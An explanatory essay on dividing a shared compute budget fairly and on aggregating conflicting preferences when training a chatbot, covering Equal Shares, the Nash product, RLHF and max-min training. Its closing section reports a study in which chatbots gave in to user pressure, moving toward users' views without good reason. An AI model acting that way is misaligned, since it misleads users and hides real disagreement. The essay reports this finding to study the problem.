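Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron's own rule, the Method of Equal Shares, finds such groups from the ballots. It gives each member an equal share of the budget, here 10 hours, and uses a member's hours only on projects she approves. A project qualifies only if its supporters have enough hours left between them to run it, and they contribute as equally as they can. When several projects qualify, the rule picks the one that takes the fewest hours per supporter. It then deducts those hours and repeats until no project qualifies.

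A health project costs each of its 60 supporters 3.33 hours, while a language project costs each of its 40 supporters 5 hours.

| Project funded | Charge per supporter | Credit left, health member | Credit left, language member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10 | 10 |
| First health project | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Second health project | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Third health project | 3.33 | 0 | 10 |
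| First language project | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second language project | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The network runs three health projects and two language projects, in line with the 60 to 40 split of its members.

The rule has a proven general guarantee. If the members of a group all approve some set of projects, and their combined credit could cover the whole set, at least one of them ends up with as many approved projects as the set contains. The 40 language members have 400 hours of credit, enough for two projects. As long as they all have at least 5 hours left, they can fund a language project at 5 hours each, so the rule never takes more than that from any of them for a single project. The first member to drop below 5 hours must therefore have helped fund at least two projects. If nobody drops below 5 hours, the rule can't stop before it has funded two language projects. The guarantee covers only one member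 because no rule can promise as much to every member of every such group.

It also doesn't help small groups. Nineteen members who agree on a 200-hour project have only 190 hours between them. An operator who sets a minimum project size therefore also decides how large a minority must be to be guaranteed anything.

Members can also give projects scores instead of approvals. Each supporter then pays in proportion to her score, so the rule looks for the smallest number ρ that satisfies

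Σ min(*b*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ(*c*)·ρ) = cost(*c*),

where *b*ᵢ is member *i*'s remaining credit and *u*ᵢ(*c*) is her score for project *c*. This brings back interpersonal comparison. If one member scores everything twice as high as another, she pays twice as much for the projects they both want, even if they want them equally. Giving everyone the same number of points to distribute prevents this, but has the same drawback as capping every group's scale at 100.

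### Credit that nobody can spend

Suppose the speech tool for clinics is also on the ballot. It takes 200 hours, like the other projects, and all 40 language members and 30 of the health members approve it. Each of these 70 supporters would contribute 2.86 hours, so the rule selects it first, followed by two health projects and one language project. The health members then have 114 hours of credit left and the language members have 86. Their combined 200 hours would be enough for one more project, but neither group has enough for one alone, so the hours go unused.

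*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) finds that the Method of Equal Shares on its own spends an average of only 45% of the budget in real city elections. Underspending is a bigger problem for compute, because unused GPU-hours expire, whereas a city may be able to carry unspent money over to the next year.

The usual remedy is to pretend that everyone has slightly more credit, run the rule again from the beginning, and repeat until the chosen projects fill the real budget. With 12 hours of credit each, the health members have enough for a third project, which brings the total to 1,000 hours. The language members get two projects they approve, the speech tool and one of their own, which is as many as 40% of the budget would cover.

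### Budgets that can be split finely

Some projects can use almost any amount of compute. For example, a dataset can be larger or smaller, and a safety study can test more or fewer models. Several other rules are available for budgets spent on such projects.

Suppose five members share 1,000 hours of compute, and each cares only about how many hours go to projects they approve. Ada approves an open model. Ben approves the model and a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), and Cleo approves the model and a safety study. Dan approves a dataset and the benchmark, and Eva approves the dataset and the safety study. The table shows how four rules would divide the hours and how many would go to projects each member approves.

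| Rule | Model | Dataset | Benchmark | Safety study | For Ada | For Ben, Cleo | For Dan, Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Each divides her 200 hours evenly | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Each backs her most popular project | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 700 | 300 |
| Largest Nash product | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 400 |

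Maximising total utility puts everything into the model, which has the most supporters, so Dan and Eva get nothing.

Letting each member control 200 hours protects them but wastes some of the gains from pooling. If each member divides her hours evenly among the projects she approves, Ada's project gets 400 hours. Maximizing the Nash product gives it 600 and leaves everyone else as well off. Members coordinate better if each gives her hours to the most popular project she approves, splitting them when projects tie. This is still inefficient, because moving the benchmark's 100 hours to the model and the safety study's 100 hours to the dataset would help Ada and hurt nobody.

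Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, recommend the Nash product for budgets made up of voluntary contributions. They prove that it uses each member's contribution only on projects she approves. In the example, Ada, Ben and Cleo's hours go to the model, and Dan and Eva's go to the dataset. Members can reach this division without a central calculation. Each first divides her hours evenly among the projects she approves, then repeatedly redivides them in proportion to the total hours each of those projects is receiving. The model's total rises from 400 hours to 467 in the next round and approaches 600.

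Brandl and colleagues also prove that if a member contributes an extra hour, the projects she approves gain at least an hour in total. If Dan kept his 200 hours, maximising the product would give 533 hours to the model and 267 to the safety study, neither of which he approves. If he joins, the dataset he approves gets 400 hours. Under the largest-total rule, his hours would go to the model, so he would do better to stay out. In Italy, taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a single non-profit organisation, and more than 10 million did so in 2017. Brandl and colleagues suggest that if taxpayers listed all the organisations they found acceptable, the state could find a division that every taxpayer prefers.

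The Nash product works less well for projects that need a fixed amount. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes a town with a budget of $90,000. Its 60,000 left-side residents want three projects costing $20,000 each, and its 30,000 right-side residents want one project that costs more than their $30,000 share. The town can afford either all three left-side projects or two of them and the right-side one. The Nash product is zero whenever someone gets nothing, so maximizing it always funds the right-side project, and the left side loses a project it could have paid for with its own share. This lets a group take more than its share by wanting something expensive, though some people would call the result fairer because the right side would otherwise get nothing.

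### The core

Economists have a stricter test of fairness between groups, called the core. A division is in the core if no group could leave with its proportional share of the budget and fund something that all its members prefer. Five health projects fail this test because the 40 language members could leave with 400 hours and run two projects of their own. Three health and two language projects pass it. Members of a public cluster may not be allowed to take hours with them, so the core is a thought experiment about what each group is owed.

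When the budget is finely divisible, maximizing the Nash product always gives a division in the core. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) connects this result to the Lindahl equilibrium. In this kind of market, each person faces her own prices, rather than the shared prices of an ordinary market, and at those prices everyone wants the same set of public projects. Here, Ada, Ben and Cleo each pay a third of an hour for every hour the model receives, and Dan and Eva each pay half an hour for every hour the dataset receives. With 200 hours each, they can fund exactly 600 hours for the model and 400 for the dataset. The benchmark gets nothing because Ben would pay at most a third of an hour for each hour it receives and Dan at most half, which together is less than the full hour needed.

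When projects need fixed amounts of compute, a division in the core may not exist. Peters and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew whether one always exists, even with approval ballots and when every project needs the same amount. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) proves that one does for up to eight voters, but the proof does not cover a network of 100. Equal Shares always produces a division, but it can fall outside the core.

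### Why some members gain by lying

Maximising total utility is efficient and strategy-proof (members can't gain by lying about their preferences), but it can leave some members with nothing. Spending each member's share on the most popular project she approves is strategy-proof and fair to minorities, but inefficient. Maximising the Nash product (the product of members' utilities) is efficient and fair, but not strategy-proof. In 2021, Brandl and colleagues proved that no rule can be efficient and strategy-proof while giving every member some hours on a project she approves.

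*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) gives a general proof for six or more members and four or more projects, which works through 386 sets of ballots found with a computer. It also gives a short proof for five members, which assumes that the rule ignores the names of members and projects. The short proof uses the same four projects as before. Suppose that Eva now actually approves the model and the dataset, and that everyone else's approvals are unchanged.

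1. If Eva votes honestly, the dataset and the benchmark are in identical positions. Dan approves both, Eva approves the model and the dataset, and Ben approves the model and the benchmark. A rule that ignores names must give the two projects equal hours.
2. Dan approves nothing else, so both projects must get more than zero. Eva doesn't approve the benchmark, so some of the hours go to a project she doesn't want.
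3. Now suppose Eva claims to approve the dataset and the safety study instead. The ballots then match the earlier table, and the benchmark and the safety study are in identical positions, so they must also get equal hours.
4. Those hours must be zero, because moving them to the model and the dataset would help Ada and hurt nobody. All 1,000 hours therefore go to the model and the dataset, both of which Eva really approves, so she gains by lying.

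Under the Nash product, when Eva pretends not to care about the model, the hours on projects she approves rise from about 870 to 1,000, and the hours on projects Ben approves fall from about 870 to 600.

The Nash product can still be useful, because it limits what a member can gain by lying. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves that a member can at most double their utility this way. Under several rival rules, the possible gain keeps growing with the number of members or projects. In the paper's experiments, someone could gain by lying under the Nash product on almost every set of ballots, but the gains were never large. As in the auction, to gain by lying a member also needs a good guess at what the others want, which is harder among 100 strangers than among three groups that have shared a cluster for years.

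Barring people from using projects they claimed to dislike can also discourage lying. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) considers a rule that applies max-min fairness to the members' utilities, and nobody gains by lying under this rule if such a bar is enforced. An operator could enforce it for a dataset behind a login but not for an open model. The rule also doesn't account for group size, so if 98 members backed one project and two backed another, each project would get half the hours.

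### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed another way to pay for shared projects in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). In quadratic funding, people contribute their own money and a sponsor adds to it. If person *i* gives *c*ᵢ, the project receives

*F* = (Σ √*c*ᵢ)².

If 40 speakers of the minority language each pay for one GPU-hour, their project receives 1,600 hours, of which the sponsor pays for 1,560. A project with a single donor who pays for 40 hours gets no match.

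The square roots are meant to prevent free-riding. Each extra unit that person *i* gives raises *F* by Σ√*c*ⱼ/√*c*ᵢ, so she keeps giving until another unit of funding is worth √*c*ᵢ/Σ√*c*ⱼ to her. These values sum to 1 across all contributors, so the last unit of funding is worth what it costs. The calculation measures value by willingness to pay, so it favours wealthy contributors.

Quadratic funding also assumes that everyone acts alone, and its inventors call collusion and fraud its central vulnerabilities. Suppose two people can each pay for 100 hours. If each gives everything to her own project, each project gets 100 hours. If each splits her hours equally between the two projects, each project gets 200. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that each person is tempted to break such a deal. If one gives all 100 to her own project while still receiving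 the other's 50, her project gets about 291 hours and her partner's gets only 50. A person who registers ten fake accounts doesn't have to rely on a partner, and can get 1,000 hours for her project by spreading her 100 across them.

Checking identities deals with fake accounts, and a limited matching fund makes collusion less profitable. Real people who cooperate are harder to deal with, because speakers of the same language who encourage each other to give look much like colluders, and the scheme is supposed to reward that kind of broad support. I expect an operator would find Equal Shares much easier to defend, because agreeing on how to vote can't increase the total budget.

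### Evidence from cities

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023. It had 1 million złoty (about €220,000) for environmental projects, and 6,586 residents voted. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), the rule funded 30 of the 64 projects on the ballot, and 18% of voters got none of the projects they had voted for. With the same ballots, the usual rule, which funds projects in order of vote total, would have raised that figure to 28% and left the south of the municipality without a project. The team behind this analysis includes the rule's designers, and people might have voted differently under the usual rule. Still, the gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

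Each voter's share began at about 151 złoty, and the town had to raise it to 313 to use up the budget. One school project cost 50,000 złoty and failed because its supporters had only 49,998 left. Many of them had also voted for a more popular project, which used up part of their shares. Residents who notice this may learn to leave popular projects off their ballots and let others pay for them.

Aarau in Switzerland used the rule two months later to divide 50,000 francs. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, with some money going to every district, whereas the usual method would have funded seven, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). Researchers surveyed residents before and after the vote, and Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that voters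 preferred the new method and found it fairer, even when their own projects lost. Pournaras took part in the research. Also, only 808 people answered the second survey, compared with 3,593 for the first, so those who answered it may have been unusually keen.

*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) shows that Equal Shares, when applied to past elections, often drops one or more of the four most popular projects. Popular projects tend to be expensive, and several cheap ones can satisfy more people for the same money. With a compute budget, Equal Shares could fund many small studies and no large model, even if most members wanted the model.

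No compute programme or AI research fund seems to have used Equal Shares yet. The closest work is *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), which adapts the rule to grant-making by combining individual votes with the judgments of small groups. Cities' experience with the rule may not fully apply to compute. Most residents know whether they want a playground, and the council knows roughly what it will cost. But few members of a research network can tell whether 200 hours are enough to train a useful speech model, so experts might need to check proposals before the vote.

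Approval ballots also can't record an objection. The language members can withhold approval from a model trained on recordings of their ceremonies, but the rule treats them the same as people who don't care about it. The project still goes ahead if its supporters' shares of the compute budget cover it. If the members fund a single model together, they still have to agree on how it should behave.

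## Dividing influence over a single AI system

Suppose the research network's 60 health members and 40 language members pool their hours and train one medical chatbot. A patient asks it about a traditional remedy. The health members want the chatbot to recommend the clinic's treatment and leave the remedy out. The language members want it to explain the remedy as well, because the remedy is part of the way of life they are trying to preserve. The two groups could have divided their 1,000 GPU-hours 60 to 40, but they have to share the single answer the chatbot gives the patient.

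### One policy or several versions

The members can share influence over the chatbot in two ways. They can agree on a joint policy, a single rule for how it responds to everyone. Or they can adapt it to each user, so that two people who ask the same question get different answers.

Adapting the chatbot is the easier choice when an answer matters mainly to the person who receives it, as when one user likes short replies. The remedy is a harder case because the patient may belong to neither group, so someone still has to decide which version he gets. The health members would also object to a version that led other people to skip treatment. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that a system can work almost perfectly by one group's standards and still serve that group at the expense of others. He suggests asking whether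 a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost".

A party that dislikes the joint policy may also leave and get its own system. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a couple who disagree about how a domestic robot should handle their conflicting commands and might end up with one each. Two states that disagreed in this way might race to build rival military systems, leaving less time to make them safe. A joint policy therefore has to offer each party more than that party expects from its own system.

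### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the members consider three answers to the patient's question, and each group rates them from 0 to 100.

| Answer | Health members | Language members |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical: recommends the treatment only | 100 | 0 |
| Combined: explains the treatment and the remedy | 60 | 100 |
| Traditional: explains the remedy only | 0 | 70 |

The economist John Harsanyi showed what form an efficient joint policy must take, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive a version of his theorem for AI systems. It assumes that the parties agree on how likely each outcome is under each policy, and that the system may choose between policies at random. Every Pareto efficient policy then maximises

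*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂

for some fixed weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

The proof is easiest to see on a graph that shows each answer as a point, with the health members' utility on the horizontal axis and the language members' utility on the vertical axis. The three answers are at (100, 0), (60, 100) and (0, 70), and choosing between them at random can reach any point in the triangle they form. The efficient policies lie on the edge from (100, 0) to (60, 100), because both groups could gain from a move away from any other point in the triangle. 5*u*₁ + 2*u*₂ equals 500 along that edge and is smaller elsewhere in the triangle, so the efficient policies maximise a weighted sum with weights of 5/7 and 2/7. The same argument works in general because a region formed by random mixing has no dents, so a straight line can always touch it at an efficient point without cutting through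 it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

However, the weights are not shares of influence, because a small change in them can reverse the outcome. At a health weight of 0.70, the combined answer has the larger sum and the language members get everything they want, but at 0.72 the clinical answer wins and they get nothing. Weights based on headcount, 0.6 and 0.4, give the combined answer a sum of 76 and the clinical answer 60.

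Any positive weights lead to an efficient policy, so the members can't use the theorem to choose among them. They could set the weights by headcount or past contributions, as with GPU-hours, or use the weights implied by a bargain over the policy. Harsanyi favoured equal weight for each person because he thought someone who didn't know which member she was would choose it.

### Putting different values on one scale

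A weight of 0.6 means nothing until the members fix the scales, because changing the units changes the weighted sum, just as it changed the total scores at the cluster.

The usual remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities in the same way. Range normalisation, used in the table, sets each party's worst option to 0 and its best to 100. The result then depends on which options are on the list. If the members remove the traditional answer, which no efficient policy uses, the combined answer becomes the health members' worst option. Its score for them drops from 60 to 0, because their dislike of the traditional answer no longer makes the gap between the other two look small. With headcount weights, the clinical answer now beats the combined one by 60 to 40.

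Variance normalisation divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average. In a longer list of ten answers, one party rates nine at 100 and one, which draws on ceremonial recordings, at 0, for a standard deviation of 30. Another party rates five answers at 100 and five at 0, for a standard deviation of 50. Range normalisation treats the gap between best and worst as equal for the two parties. Variance normalisation makes the gap 3.3 units for the first party and 2 for the second, so the party with a single strong objection has more say on that point.

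This seems reasonable, since the first party asks for little else. But whoever writes the list can remove its extra weight by adding eight near-copies of the offending answer, which would raise the first party's standard deviation to 50. Copies don't affect range normalisation, but one far-fetched and horrible option can shrink the differences between a party's scores for all the other options. Both methods also assume that the parties have equally much at stake, which nobody could establish for the three groups at the cluster.

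### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parties agree about the facts. People with different values often don't, and Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights can then be inefficient.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

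An even split of the cake is worth 20 each to Alice and Bob, and the whole cake is worth 30 to either of them. They could instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour, to an even split.

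No fixed weights produce it. If Alice's weight is *r*, the robot compares 30*r* for giving her the cake, 20 for splitting it and 30(1 − *r*) for giving it to Bob. It splits the cake when *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives all of it to the person with more weight, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but even then either Alice or Bob can't expect more than 20.

Critch and Russell show that an efficient system must do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to work out what that party can expect from an action, and it must change the weights as events bear out one party's predictions better than another's. At each step, it maximises

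Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · *P*ⱼ(*o*) · *E*ⱼ[*u*ⱼ],

where *P*ⱼ(*o*) is the probability that party *j* gave to what the system has observed so far, and *E*ⱼ[*u*ⱼ] is the utility that party *j* would now expect from the action. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the robot would still have split it.

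When the parties share the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. When their beliefs differ, influence can shift quickly between them. Suppose the audit and health groups share a system with equal weights, and the audit group expects a serious fault on 20% of days while the health group expects one on 5%. After ten days without a fault, the audit group has only 15% of the total weight. Its forecast was poor, but that isn't evidence that its values deserve less attention. The audit group might still accept such a policy at the start, because it expects to gain weight.

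### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would require a group's decision to follow its members' unanimous preferences only where the members also agree on the probabilities.

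The cake example shows how strong this objection is. Under the bet, Alice and Bob's expectations add up to 54, but one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, whatever colour the cake is. An even split gives them 20 each, or 40 in total. An onlooker who thinks the cake is red with probability *p* expects the bet to give Alice 30*p* and Bob 30(1 − *p*). These amounts add up to 30, so they can't both reach 20. By any single set of beliefs, then, the bet leaves at least one of them worse off in expectation than the split.

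One reply is that adults are entitled to bet. If Alice and Bob both understand the policy and each bears only their own loss, a robot that overrules them is imposing its own view of the facts. This reply is convincing when the stake is cake, but much weaker when a government or a group's leaders make the bet and other people bear the loss.

The parties could also compare evidence before they settle the policy. Critch and Russell assume that the parties have already done so, and that each knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change her own. Critch and Russell suggest that later work might adjust parties' weights to reward them for sharing information. If a disagreement remains, the parties could accept only policies that would look good to everyone under at least one shared set of beliefs. This test rules out the cake bet but still allows trades based on different values. However,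 Alice and Bob would then each expect 20 from the joint robot instead of 27, so each would have more reason to buy a separate one.

A party that loses its bet may also refuse to honour the contract. Critch and Russell say that such contracts help only if the parties are willing to honour them once the outcomes of the bets are known. A couple sharing a cake would probably do so, but I would not count on two states sharing a military system to do the same.

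### How training on preferences counts votes

Developers rarely ask anyone for utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores match the choices as closely as possible. The standard formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

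*P*(A beats B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

If the members compare only the clinical and combined answers, the 60 health members choose the clinical one and the 40 language members choose the combined one. The clinical answer's score is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Despite this small lead, a chatbot that only maximises the score will give the clinical answer every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the same happens with any majority, however slim, and that a tiny shift of opinion across the halfway mark completely reverses the chatbot's behaviour.

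In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving away from the model they started with. It then gives answer *y* with a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β), where π₀(*y*) is how often the starting model gave that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the trained chatbot gives the clinical answer 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. If the starting model gave the clinical answer 20% of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to just 27%. An engineer who sets β for technical reasons therefore also decides how much the majority's lead affects the chatbot's answers.

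With more than two answers, the majority's preferred answer may not win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. Suppose the members now compare all three answers. Both groups' rankings follow from the table.

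- The clinical answer wins 60% of comparisons with each of the others, so its average is 60%.
- The combined answer wins 40% against the clinical one and 100% against the traditional one, for an average of 70%.
- The traditional answer wins 40% and 0%, for an average of 20%.

The combined answer now has the highest score because the traditional answer was added to the comparisons. The traditional answer is nobody's favourite, and no member has changed her mind about the combined answer.

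Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group must prefer one option to another whenever every member does, no single member may always get her way, and the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Borda count breaks the last condition, as the traditional answer shows. A weighted sum of utilities avoids Arrow's result because it uses the strength of members' preferences as well as their order. Range normalisation breaks the last condition again, because the scale depends on which options are on the list.

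Members may also lie about their preferences. If the health members falsely rank the traditional answer above the combined one, the combined answer's average falls to 40%, and the clinical answer wins with 60%. The language members can respond by claiming to like the traditional answer best. Its average then rises to 70%, so the chatbot gives the answer that the health members like least. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that members can sometimes get a better result by lying under any rule that picks one winner without using chance, allows at least three options to win, and doesn't let one member decide every outcome. A single paid rater among thousands can't change much by lying, but an organised group of them might.

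Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 50, showing it would raise average utility by 9.2 points, but training on the comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. Standard training does rank answers by average utility when people's differences are like random noise that affects every answer equally. The ranking can be wrong when a minority cares much more about one particular answer.

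Some researchers replace the reward model with Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) compares the methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility each method achieves. If *s* measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer, this ratio is at most about *s*/2 for Nash learning. For RLHF it can reach at least about *s*, and with the penalty for moving away from the starting model it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which answers people compare. This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning if the aim is average satisfaction. But when the choice is between two answers, Nash learning doesn't help the 40 language members, because it still always chooses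 the clinical answer.

### Max-min and proportional rules

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies max-min fairness to training. The developer chooses how many groups to sort people into, and the method starts with a rough reward model for each group. It assigns each person to the model that best predicts her choices, refits the models and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot step by step, each time raising the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

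In the remedy example, this rule has the chatbot give the clinical answer in about 29% of conversations and the combined answer in 71%, so each group has an average utility of about 71. The rule requires measuring the groups' utilities on a common scale, because otherwise there is no way to identify which group is worst off. It also ignores group size, so a language group with two members would have as much influence as one with 40.

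A proportional rule instead gives each group's favourite answer a share that reflects the group's size. The simplest version picks a random member for each conversation and gives her favourite answer, so here it would give the clinical answer 60% of the time. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses chance. But Kim and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply it. If half the members rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison would also be a tie if the members were spread evenly over all six possible rankings, but then B would be the favourite of a third of them instead of none.

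Their own method works out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons and chooses a policy close to those sizes. It guarantees each group's favourite answer at least a fraction of its proportional share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. A developer can also adjust the method to favour an answer that beats every other by majority vote, if one exists.

| Rule | Clinical answer | Combined answer | Health members | Language members |
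|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty, two answers compared | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| RLHF without a penalty, three answers compared | 0% | 100% | 60 | 100 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 60 | 100 |
| Random member's favourite | 60% | 40% | 84 | 40 |
| Max-min | 29% | 71% | 71 | 71 |

Proportional shares make more sense for GPU-hours than for answers. A patient who gets the clinical answer because of a random draw may reasonably feel that there should have been a better reason for choosing it. And if two members in 100 wanted the chatbot to help with poisonings, under a strictly proportional rule it would help in 2% of the relevant conversations. The members would have to exclude some answers before applying the rule, and they may disagree about which ones.

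### Whether a minority's gains cost the majority

Collective Constitutional AI was an early attempt to give the public influence over a chatbot by finding principles with broad support. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. They used Polis, an online platform that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. Polis measures agreement across groups by multiplying each group's level of support, much like the Nash product. A principle with 90% support in one group and 10% in the other scores 0.09, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36. Anthropic trained a model on the principles that scored well and reported that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles, with similar results on language and mathematics tests.

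Nobody loses much under such a rule, because it excludes divisive principles. But the chatbot still has to answer questions about the subjects those principles covered. If the health and language members had split over a principle about remedies, the principle would probably have failed, and the chatbot's answers about remedies would have depended on the rest of its training.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested a sharper conflict in a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

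They then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on three pairs of conflicting preferences. The table shows how often each version beat the original model by the standards of the first and second group.

| Preferences | RLHF, groups ten to one | RLHF, equal groups | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 55.1% and 45.1% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Second pair | 54.0% and 46.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
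| Third pair | 56.0% and 45.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

Compared with ordinary training on ten-to-one data, max-min raised the smaller group's results by 10 to 15 points without lowering the larger group's. But the max-min model seems to have been trained on equal amounts of data from both groups, so the middle column is a fairer comparison, and there the second group gains two to eight points. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 was used as both the users and the judge, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

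Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar result for two conflicting aims. They trained a reward model on a dataset in which half the comparisons favor helpful answers and half favor harmless ones. The model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Their alternative estimates a range of scores for each answer, to reflect the disagreement in the data, then rates the answer by the bottom of that range. One version did so on 13% of the prompts, scoring the harmful answer higher, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

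These experiments suggest that ordinary training often neglects a minority without helping the majority much. They don't show that protecting a minority never makes the majority worse off. A review can be both positive and short, but no answer about the remedy gives both groups what they want most. Max-min training would take the health members from 100 to 71.

Adapting the chatbot to each group avoids that trade-off but doesn't work equally well for every group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* reviews several such methods, some of which learn a user's preferences by asking her to compare a few well-chosen answers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) adapts a model to 13 groups, using the same amount of data and training for each, and finds that some groups gain more than others. This doesn't necessarily mean the method is unfair, since some groups' opinions may have been closer to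 the original model's. The training also keeps only the most popular option within a group and rejects all others, even those a large minority chose, so a member of the language group who prefers the clinical answer would get a version that suits her neighbours.

Competition between providers might help people whom one system serves badly. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) compares demographic groups' survey answers with those of several language models. On average, the match improved as more models became available, but it stayed worse for some groups than for others. The models were not competing for users, so the test shows only that a wider choice of models can help.

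### What these methods can hide

Researchers now call this field pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three aims within it. A model can present the range of views that people hold, as the combined answer does. It can follow a particular perspective on request, as a version adapted to the language members does. Or it can give answers in the same proportions as a population, as under the 60 to 40 rule. The survey sorts 29 papers into 38 entries, only four of which concern the first aim.

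A model can meet the third aim and still misrepresent every group. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equal-sized group answer yes to a question. A model that swaps the two rates still says yes half the time overall, so it matches the population exactly. An auditor would have to test each group separately to find the error, and small groups may have too few respondents for a reliable test.

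Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that an AI system can represent opinions in accurate proportion and still hide disagreement from its users. If a chatbot agrees with whatever each user believes, its answers taken together will reflect the whole range of opinion, but each user will see only her own view.

To test this, they wrote 198 two-step conversations in which a user makes a debatable claim and then insists on a stronger version without giving any new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of them. When it changed its position, outside annotators judged that it had a good reason in only 18% of cases and had given in to pressure in 49%. GPT-4o moved towards the user's view in 81% of a smaller set of 100 conversations. The models held firm more often on questions with checkable answers than on personal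 or professional ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues present the study as an illustration because they wrote the prompts themselves and tested only two models, which are no longer recent. They also accept that judging whether a reason is good involves values. An annotator who trusts only published research might score the same conversation differently from one who also trusts lived experience.

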